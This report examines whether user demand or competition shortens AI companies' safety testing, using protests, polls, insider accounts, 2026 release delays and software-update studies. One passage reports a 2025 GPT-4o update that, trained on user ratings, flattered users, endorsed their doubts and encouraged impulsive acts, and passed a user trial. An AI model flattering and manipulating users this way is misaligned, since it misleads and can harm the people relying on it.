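In a 2026 study of the #Keep4o protest, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts. Some people relied on the model for their work, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model seems to have helped turn individual complaints into a campaign. Because the posts came from people who cared enough to protest, they can explain the campaign but can't show how many users felt the same way.

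In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates demand, because only paying customers could select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. That is still a small minority, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users it amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

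The protests show that a new release can make some customers unhappy even if it does better on most tests. A company could satisfy these customers by keeping the old model running, which would use computing power but would not require it to finish the next model sooner. This demand alone therefore gives a company no reason to shorten testing.

But the demand to keep GPT-4o isn't a demand for safety either. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to the model because it flattered users too much, and some people may have liked GPT-4o for related reasons. Keeping an old model available can mean keeping its weaknesses too, so a company that does so may still have to improve the model's safeguards.

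### What people say about speed and safety

Surveys in the United States have found large majorities in favour of more caution:

| Survey | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
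| Axios Harris poll, May 2025 | Should companies develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs? | 77% said they should |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | 64% wanted none until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% supported fast development with little regulation |

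The table paraphrases the questions. Their wording probably affects the size of the majorities, since few people will argue against getting something right the first time. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and its question concerns systems far beyond an ordinary chatbot update. Even so, only a very large bias could explain Gallup's 80% to 9% result if most people preferred speed.

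The Axios Harris question is the most relevant to testing time because it is about what companies should do. But it doesn't specify how long the delay would be or what respondents would have to give up. Someone might support "slow" development in general and still be annoyed if the next version of their coding assistant came out a month late.

A more useful survey would ask people to choose between two subscriptions at the same price, one that provides each new model immediately and one that provides it four weeks later, after independent tests. Researchers could then vary the delay and the price to find out how much people would pay to avoid waiting. They should separately survey people who use AI every day for work, since those people bring in much of the revenue.

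### Why people can want caution and still switch

People can tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down, then start using a new model the next morning, without contradicting themselves. The company finished its pre-deployment testing before the release, so refusing to use the model would not extend that testing. If enough people refused, though, the company might behave differently next time.

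One person's refusal to use a new model would hardly affect the company. Suppose getting the model a month earlier is worth $5 to each user, while the lower risk from an extra month of testing at every company would be worth $20 to each. All users would be better off if every company waited. But a user who waits alone gives up the $5 and faces almost the same risk, so it makes sense to use the new model while supporting a rule that would delay it. Drivers make a similar choice when they support a petrol tax but keep driving until it passes.

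The surveys and the usage data also cover different people. Gallup asked the general public, including people who never use AI, while Vercel and OpenRouter mostly record developers' decisions. The caution in the surveys and the impatience in the usage data could therefore come from separate groups. If so, a company that listens mainly to its highest-paying customers would hear more impatience than exists among the people its models could harm.

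## What companies say drives release dates, and what happened when releases were held back

When people inside AI companies explain a hurried release, they usually mention competitors and only occasionally users. Their accounts cover a handful of launches, most of them OpenAI's, and many of the speakers are anonymous or defending their own decisions. In June and July 2026, the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for two or three weeks, and no published figure shows clear damage to either company. This is weak evidence of what happens when users have to wait, because customers had few better models to switch to.

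### A launch date and a party

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the events told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush those tests to meet the date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. One of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

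A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the newspaper a fuller account. In April he saw that time would be short and spoke to senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results for OpenAI's leaders.

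The tests took one week. The representative said this was enough to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to work that way again. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree that the tests had to fit into one week before a fixed date. OpenAI also reported ten weeks of red-teaming for the same model, but that was a separate exercise. The fallback plan makes the party less alarming, because OpenAI could have kept its date without releasing the new version. But the plan would have worked only if any danger showed up within the week and the advisers had time to notice it.

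Nobody in the report explains why the launch had to be in May. Jan Leike, who co-led another of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". Both blamed the company's priorities and did not mention users.

### Days where GPT-4 had months

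In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

One of them, who knew about the testing of o3, said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This is the most direct statement from an insider that demand shortens safety testing. However, the person didn't say whose demand it was, and may have known how many days the testers got but only been guessing at how executives chose the launch date.

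Others in the same report cited competition with rivals. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the claim that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says AI companies in general are "all in a rush".

User demand and competition could both have shortened safety testing. OpenAI gained users and rivals between GPT-4 and o3, so we can't tell from the drop in testing time, from six months to days, which mattered more.

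OpenAI had committed to testing how much some of its models could help a determined wrongdoer after fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on specialist material. These tests need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI's answer that automation had made its tests more efficient does not address this complaint.

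OpenAI said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. A company can leave out a slow test for lack of time, money or interest, so the omission doesn't prove that launch dates caused it. But the omission does mean that comparing months of testing with days of testing may miss part of what changed.

### When users' approval outweighed testers' doubts

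Two weeks later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that went wrong for a different reason. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault may have reached many people in those few days.

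OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During the last stage of training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

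The updated model then did well in automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

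The user trial was a weak check because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had shaped the training. A model trained to please people will probably pass a trial that measures whether people are pleased. Running the trial for another month would have produced more approval, whereas investigating the testers' unease for a few days might have revealed the fault.

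Users had not been impatient for this update, which OpenAI expected to be subtle and did not announce in advance. Users' preferences still weakened the safety check, because OpenAI treated their approval as evidence that the model was ready. This problem is separate from any effect of user demand on release dates, and slower releases would not fix it.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to have volunteers try some models in an extra "alpha" phase before release. These changes could delay a launch, but they mainly change the grounds for blocking one.

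### The "code red" of December 2025

The best-documented case of a company reacting to the loss of users began when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025:

- On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported. He put off other work, including advertising and AI agents.
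- On 5 December, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month to 9 December, according to Sun (2025).
- On 9 December, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company was starting to push on the rate at which its models improved in certain areas (Fortune (2025) carried his remarks).
- On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

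OpenAI's "code red" memo came as ChatGPT's traffic was falling and the company worried about losing consumers to Google, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Some employees reportedly asked to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the memo had set the release date. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Companies such as Notion and Shopify had been trying it for several weeks, so a working version must have existed before the memo.

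Simo's account and The Verge's can both be largely true. The memo could not have caused OpenAI to build a model that customers were already using, but it could have moved up the launch of a nearly finished one by a few days to three weeks. The last tests and fixes happen in that period, so launching two weeks earlier can matter even if the project took a year.

It is unclear whether safety testing suffered. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted to improve the model, which could mean making it safer or just more useful.

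Pressure from users and pressure from rivals are hard to separate here too, because the danger was that users would switch to Google. None of the reports describes users asking for a new model by a certain date.

Gemini 3 affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Executives have to set release dates before they know how many users will leave, so fear of losing users can shorten testing even if those users would have stayed.

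### What executives and filings gave as reasons in 2026

In the first week of September 2026, when four large companies released models, Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's Chinese summary. The remark may have been light-hearted. The end of the holidays would help explain a busy week in September, but not why the whole year was faster than the last.

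Two outsiders gave CNBC another explanation. Ahmed Abbasi, the Notre Dame professor, said it was no coincidence that the launches fell in the same week. Noah Faro, head of technology at the financial AI company Farsight, said companies can tell what their rivals are planning because rented computing power becomes scarce when someone needs a lot of it. Gossip also travels quickly through the industry.

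If companies do time their launches around each other, a company could lose testing time by launching early to beat a rival, or gain some by holding a finished model until a rival launches. Astra came out in that crowded week even though OpenAI had already slowed its release to add safety tests, as Axios reported.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's success (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The release would come before the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. One person familiar with the discussions said Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of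 its decision. The company declined to comment.

Reuters gives the clearest account of pressure from investors. Some told Reuters that Astra had made them reconsider whether Anthropic still led the market for business AI. Others saw no serious threat, because large companies are slow to replace suppliers. Investors also wanted profits sooner as interest rates rose, and Anthropic was weighing the cost of new models against its profitability. Pressure for profit could therefore lead to fewer releases, but also to less spending on testing.

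A company can relieve some of this pressure by staying private. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so.

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must file before selling shares to the public. Risks to the business fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or decide against them because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Those customers would have legal and reputational worries, which a faster release would not ease.

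The filing's account of competition is closer to the race models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the newsletter writer known as thezvi, highlights Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. By his reading, Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, perhaps because it was addressing investors.

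Two other details of the filing suggest that Anthropic has some room to resist impatient customers and shareholders. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra. By the usual definition, this means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had left. The average could hide the loss of many small customers, but the company still had plenty of loyal ones. A separate trust can also appoint a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Shareholders who dislike a delay therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters, though they can sell their shares, which may hurt the company.

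*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. This reason involves neither customers nor shareholders. Yet Pachocki also argued that no company had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard. A company can train a model for defence without selling it to the public, so his argument supports fast research more than fast releases.

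### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Executives can say they would lose customers if they delayed a release, without having to prove it. In the summer of 2026, government action caused two delays that the companies had not chosen.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to *The White House Speed Limiter* (2026), so it withdrew both models worldwide. They were offline for 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, and returned on 1 July.

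At the government's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners from 26 June to 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

If users were as impatient as companies fear, Anthropic should have lost business in June. The available figures show little sign of it:

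| Measure | Before the withdrawal | Period including the withdrawal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel | 61% in April, 65% in May | 61% in June | – |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $10.9 billion forecast for April–June | About $11.6 billion for April–June | $16.8 billion for July–September |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $50 billion thought possible by July | – | More than $65 billion by the end of July |

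The two forecasts come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, published before the withdrawal. Mowshowitz gives the July–September revenue and its 45% growth over the previous quarter, which together imply about $11.6 billion for April–June. The Straits Times reported the annualised figure for July. Anthropic's share on Vercel fell four points in June after rising four in May, so the June fall is an ordinary monthly change.

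Anthropic therefore seems to have beaten its forecasts despite losing its best model for most of the last three weeks of the quarter. However, the forecasts may have been cautious, and a modest loss would not have been visible in the figures. The withdrawal covered about 18 of the quarter's 91 days, so if it cut revenue by 5% on those days, the quarter's revenue would have been only about 1% lower, or roughly $0.1 billion. That difference would be undetectable when revenue had more than doubled since the previous quarter.

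Vercel's figures are monthly and Anthropic's quarterly, so neither can show whether customers left on 13 June and came back on 2 July. Daily counts from Vercel, OpenRouter or Anthropic could show this. There is even less evidence about the effect of OpenAI's delay. Its annualised revenue passed $40 billion in July, but that figure doesn't separate the days before GPT-5.6's public release from the days after.

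### Why the test was a poor one

For most of this period, customers had no newer model to switch to:

| Dates in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | On sale | Not announced |
| 12–26 June | Withdrawn | Not announced |
| 26 June–1 July | Withdrawn | About 20 partners only |
| 1–9 July | On sale | About 20 partners only |
| From 9 July | On sale | On sale |

In June, Anthropic's customers could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they could also go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days before. From 26 June to 1 July, neither company's newest model was available to the public. While waiting for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's customers could switch to a newly available rival, Anthropic's Fable 5, only from 1 to 9 July, and they had little reason to. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Fable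 5 scored 84.3%, according to OpenAI's figures in *The White House Speed Limiter*. GPT-5.6's best published score was 91.9%, so customers who wanted an improvement that large could not get it from Anthropic and had to wait.

Both delays were also short. A business that needs weeks to test a new supplier would not start testing one because of a 13-day wait, especially after Altman had told staff that a broad release might follow in a couple of weeks. A three-month delay could have a very different effect.

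Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government withdrew it, so few customers could have built much around it. Anthropic might have lost more if businesses had relied on the model for a year. But taking a product away can annoy people more than launching it late, so the withdrawal isn't the same as delaying a launch for another three weeks of testing.

Customers knew the government was responsible for the delay, so they had no reason to think Anthropic would be slow next time. They might have reacted more strongly if Anthropic had announced an extra month of testing for every future model, because they would have expected to wait again.

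But government involvement could also have made the damage worse. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight. Business customers might also have worried about losing the product suddenly. According to Semafor, the coming share sale added to the pressure on Anthropic to get its model back. The restrictions may therefore have worried investors more than they annoyed users, although Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded, so there was no daily share price to check this against.

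The delays led to some safety work. The government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to add cybersecurity safeguards to its models, according to Smillie. Semafor had reported that Anthropic at first dismissed the government's concern that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. Both companies made these changes because they had to satisfy officials before they could sell their models, not because users were patient.

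OpenAI's delay of Astra is in some ways a better test, because the company chose it and customers could use rival models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes how OpenAI then gave businesses early access so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Within about two weeks of the launch, Astra had 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable. OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

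OpenAI may have lost some customers during the several weeks of extra work, and it might have won even more by launching earlier. But the model was strong, and it still gained customers very quickly after its release.

Anthropic's next quarter also suggests that quality mattered more than frequent releases. Its July–September revenue annualises to about $67 billion, barely more than the annualised figure for the end of July. If the two figures are comparable, most of the slowdown came after July, when Fable 5 was already back. Anthropic had also kept releasing models, with Opus 5 in July and a Fable update on 1 September. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to complaints about Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, and the strength of Astra. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in summer. His explanation is informed guesswork, but customers' complaints about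 new models are a reason to spend more time on each model.

### Which pressure insiders name, and how far to trust them

Rivals appear in more of these accounts than any other pressure:

| Case | Who explains the timing | Pressure named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff and former employees | A launch date set by leaders, for reasons not given |
| o3, April 2025 | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times | Rivals, and "more demand" |
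| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Altman's memo and press reports | Users leaving for a rival; OpenAI denies that this set the date |
| September 2026 launches | Altman | Everyone speeding up, and the end of the holidays |
| Anthropic's next model, September 2026 | Unnamed sources and investors | A rival's success and the coming sale of shares |
| Anthropic's filing, October 2026 | The company | Rivals |

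The table leaves out the flattering GPT-4o update because users' approval affected whether it launched, not how soon. Users are mentioned in two of the remaining cases, and for GPT-5.2 they matter because a rival might attract them. None of these accounts describes users wanting regular releases for their own sake.

Six cases can't show how strong each pressure is. Four involve OpenAI, partly because its former employees have been unusually willing to talk. Reporters also look for launches that caused arguments, and nobody would contact them about a model released simply because training had finished and the tests had gone well. Routine reasons for a launch date are therefore probably more common than these accounts suggest.

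The accounts are more reliable about what happened than about why. Safety staff and OpenAI's representative agree that GPT-4o's tests took a week, so there is little reason to doubt it, but neither said why leaders had chosen the release date. The evidence about o3 is weaker, because the people who described the pressure are anonymous and OpenAI disputed that its testing was inadequate.

Admissions that embarrass the speaker deserve more trust. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by revealing that it had overruled its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, although a frank apology can help a company's reputation. Simo denied that the code red set GPT-5.2's launch date, but we would expect an executive to say that whether or not it was true. The weeks of customer testing support only part of the denial.

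Blaming rivals for rushed releases is convenient for executives, who can say they had no choice, and for supporters of regulation, who can argue that no company can slow down alone. Blaming user demand would also be convenient for executives, since few companies mind telling the public how popular their products are. They seldom do so when explaining launch dates, which is weak evidence that impatient users are not their main concern.

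Securities filings carry more legal risk than interviews, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But lawyers also use the filings to list everything that could go wrong, so a warning about competition doesn't show how much competition affected any particular launch.

Records made at the time would be better evidence of what drives release dates than later explanations. A company could log when it first set each launch date, every change to it, and the reason staff gave for the change. If most dates moved earlier within days of a rival's announcement, that would support the view that competition drives them. If they moved earlier after a fall in active users, even in months when no rival had launched anything, user demand would be a more likely cause.

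## What frequent updates did to testing in browsers, apps and games

When Firefox moved from yearly releases to one every six weeks, its testers ran far fewer different tests on each version, yet people did not report noticeably more bugs per day. Browsers, phone apps and online games came under pressure to update often long before AI models did, and researchers have studied some of them before and after they sped up their releases. Developers coped by narrowing their tests, making updates smaller, hiring contractors, having staff work longer hours and fixing faults after release.

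### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. It then switched to a six-week cycle, partly to compete with Google's Chrome, which already updated every six weeks and was taking Firefox's users. AI companies have a similar fear of losing users to competitors that release more often.

Mozilla tested three versions of Firefox at once, so each version still had more than six weeks of testing. Before its general release, each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels: Nightly (an estimated 100,000 users), Aurora (1 million) and Beta (10 million). Testers could therefore have a new feature for 12 to 18 weeks.

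Mozilla argued at the time that small, frequent releases also improve quality. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, tested this claim by comparing 7 major and 79 smaller versions of Firefox from 2010 and 2011. The comparison used the crash reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla and the bugs that staff had linked to those crashes.

Khomh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of bugs reported or crashes per day after release. But when a rapid-release version crashed, it tended to do so sooner after the user opened it. They could not tell whether this was due to weaker testing or bad luck with a few bugs.

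Developers also fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16. But they fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, possibly because reports arrived faster than staff could sort them. Fixed issues also took a median of 57 days longer to reach users through Firefox's rapid releases than through its traditional ones, according to da Costa et al. (2017). The test channels may explain part of this delay, since a finished fix normally had to pass through them.

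These results are mildly reassuring about rapid releases, but they cover only five major versions on the new cycle and only bugs linked to crashes. A flaw that let someone steal passwords without crashing the browser would not have been counted.

### Fewer tests and fewer testers

For *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues collected 312,502 results from 1,547 mostly manual tests of Firefox between 2006 and 2012, and emailed questions to one of Mozilla's quality-assurance engineers.

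| | Traditional releases (Firefox 2 to 4) | Rapid releases (Firefox 5 to 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests run on one version | Almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 | 270 for Firefox 5, down to 100 for Firefox 12 |
| Operating systems tested | 12 to 17 | Usually 9 |
| Testers per day (median) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Different testers over the whole period | 6,010 | 105 |

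The last row exaggerates the loss of testers because it compares a period of about five years with one of just over a year. Even so, the number of testers per day fell while each tester's workload rose.

The engineer said the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on the parts of Firefox most likely to fail, and considered this focus the greatest strength of the new system. Its weakest point was that Mozilla found it harder to build a large community of volunteers whose computers resembled those of ordinary users. Some problems therefore surfaced only after release, "turning our release early adopters into beta testers". To keep up, Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers.

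Firefox's testers mostly repeated the same tests from one release to the next, and the sets for Firefox 11 and 12 were practically identical. Varying the tests across eight or nine releases a year could in principle have given broad coverage. With the same tests repeated, a fault they didn't cover could survive many releases in a row. An AI company that runs the same short list of tests on every upgrade takes a similar risk.

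Faster releases did not cause all of these changes. Other Mozilla projects competed for testers, and Mozilla moved some tests, such as those of different language versions, into automated systems that these records don't cover. Mäntylä and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically. After they controlled for time and the length of each release cycle, rapid releases were still associated with fewer distinct tests and fewer testers. The shorter gaps between releases explained the rise in test runs per day.

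If testers dropped many tests and users still did not report more bugs, the dropped tests may have been finding little. Smaller releases may also have needed fewer tests. We can't predict from either explanation what would happen if an AI company dropped tests for rare but catastrophic faults, because a count of everyday bugs doesn't measure the risk of those faults.

### Chrome's two-week cycle

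Chrome moved to a four-week cycle in 2021 and has released a new version every two weeks since 8 September 2026. Google's reasons are that new features reach people sooner and that smaller releases make it easier to find the change that caused a fault (Mason and Ravichandran, *Fresher features, faster fixes*, 2026).

Security is another reason for faster releases. Automated AI tools and outside researchers now report more flaws, so Google has more fixes to deliver. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before most users have the update. A faster release gives them less time. Delaying a browser update therefore carries its own safety risk. The same is true of delaying a better AI safeguard that is ready to install, but less obviously true of delaying a model with new abilities.

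Google's schedule also shows how far the release interval and the testing period can move apart. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, list the old and new dates for two versions of Chrome. Both give the same result:

| | Four-week cycle | Two-week cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Days between releases | 28 | 14 |
| Days from splitting off a version to releasing it | 29 | 22 |
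| Days in public beta testing | 27 | 20 |
| Average number of versions in public beta testing | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Google halved the time between releases but shortened the final stage of testing by only about a quarter. As a result, it has to manage more versions at once.

The change is harder on developers who build products on Chrome. BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle*, written for developers of browser-based video calls, warns that their testing window has halved. This is true for a team that can test only one version at a time, because there are now twice as many test versions, although each is available for 20 days, down from 27.

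Google also offers organisations a version that changes every eight weeks. In March, six months before the change, it predicted that improvements to its process would keep Chrome as stable as before.

### What app users think of frequent updates

Apps that update often get slightly better ratings. McIlroy, Ali and Hassan (2015), in *Fresh apps*, followed 10,713 popular free apps in Google's app store for 47 days in early 2014. About 14% updated at least every two weeks, and 1% at least weekly. The half of the apps that updated more often received a smaller share of one-star and two-star ratings, but the difference was small, and that half included apps that updated less than once every two weeks. Yang et al. also found that apps tended to have higher ratings when they went from rare to frequent updates.

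Frequently updated apps were also more likely to stay popular. Of the 100 apps that McIlroy and colleagues saw updated most often, 81% were still on a list of the most popular apps, compared with 45% of the others. McIlroy and colleagues claim only a correlation, and popularity may lead to more updates because a successful app earns more money to pay for them.

Almost half of the updates to the 100 most frequently updated apps came with no new description of what had changed. Where developers did describe the changes, 63% of the updates included bug fixes and 35% included new features. So a company can update very often without its users having asked for anything new.

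Average update rates can also hide differences in what users experience. *Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps* (2017), based on 17,820 apps, notes that four updates in one week followed by three weeks with none averages the same as one update a week. The first pattern may annoy users more. McIlroy and colleagues found two developers who had apologised to their users for updating so often.

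Some people avoid updates. *Studying the urgent updates of popular games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2016) cites a 2016 study by Nayebi and colleagues, which found that app users had mixed feelings about frequent updates and that only half installed updates automatically. Almost 20% of Firefox users stayed on an old version for a long time after the browser moved to six-week releases. Many were in companies, which lacked the time to check each new version against their own systems and found that frequent upgrades raised their support costs.

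Mozilla responded with a version that it supported for 54 weeks. AI companies also have customers who keep using an older version, such as the businesses that stayed with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Urgent repairs and long hours in games

Players on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, must install a game's latest version before they can play, and they can't go back to an earlier one. Lin and colleagues studied the 50 Steam games with the most players on 12 January 2016. They counted an update as urgent if it came out on the same day as the previous one, if it came out much sooner than was usual for that game, or if the developer called it a "hotfix".

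Forty of the 50 games had urgent updates. The other ten had fewer than seven updates each, which made urgent ones hard to identify. Among frequently updated games, 93% had at least one same-day update, compared with 40% of games whose developers saved changes for larger releases. Same-day updates also made up a larger share of all updates in the frequently updated group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the other kinds of urgent update.

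A same-day update might mean that the developer tested the previous one too little, or that it could repair a fault within hours while other developers left players waiting. Lin and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they add that games with larger releases may have had more robust updates. *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that cheap patches encourage early release. The pattern fits that prediction but does not prove that testing was worse.

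In 36% of the urgent updates, the developer changed a rule of the game, such as how long a dog chases the player before giving up. A tester working through a list of expected results might have found nothing wrong with the old rule.

Some game companies kept up with demand by working their staff harder. In April 2019, the gaming site Polygon reported that 12 current and former employees of Epic Games, the maker of the online shooter Fortnite, described regularly working more than 70 hours a week, according to Kotaku Australia. Some reported 100-hour weeks. Contract staff in testing and customer service said the company expected them to work overtime, though it was officially voluntary. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Epic devs speak out on Fortnite crunch*, one person told Polygon they had worked at least 12 hours a day, seven days a week, for four or five months.

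McAloon (2019) quotes a developer from the same report as saying, "The biggest problem is that we're patching all the time." The developer said executives wanted to keep Fortnite popular for as long as possible, especially with new competition arriving. Players' appetite for new material and the fear of losing them to rivals together drove the patching, much as they seem to drive releases in AI. Epic admitted that some employees had worked under extreme conditions but called 100-hour weeks "incredibly rare", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic claims 100-hour working weeks are ‘incredibly rare’*.

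Twelve people are too few to show how common these hours were, but Epic's admission supports the main claim. A tester who goes from 40 hours a week to 70 works 75% more. With enough overtime, a company can release updates much more often and still spend as many hours testing each one, though testers may miss faults as they tire. Testing hours alone would therefore not show the harm done by the demand for updates.

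Companies can also make players wait, and delays are common even though players are very eager for new games. *An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam* (Grewal, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined 23,485 games and found that 48% had delayed their release. These were first releases, not updates to existing games, so the developers had fewer existing customers to lose.

### How one CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers

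On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the failure disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare services. The update had passed CrowdStrike's checks, and its fault had gone unnoticed for five months.

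CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It sent out small data files describing new kinds of attack much faster, without those stages or choices, to keep up with attackers.

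CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program from February 2024. That version included a new type of data file with 21 fields, each of which could be compared with a value from the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values.

Several checks missed the mismatch:

- Developers tested the new feature by hand and with 12 automated cases. Every case allowed any value at all in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing one.
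- The feature passed a stress test on a range of operating systems and workloads.
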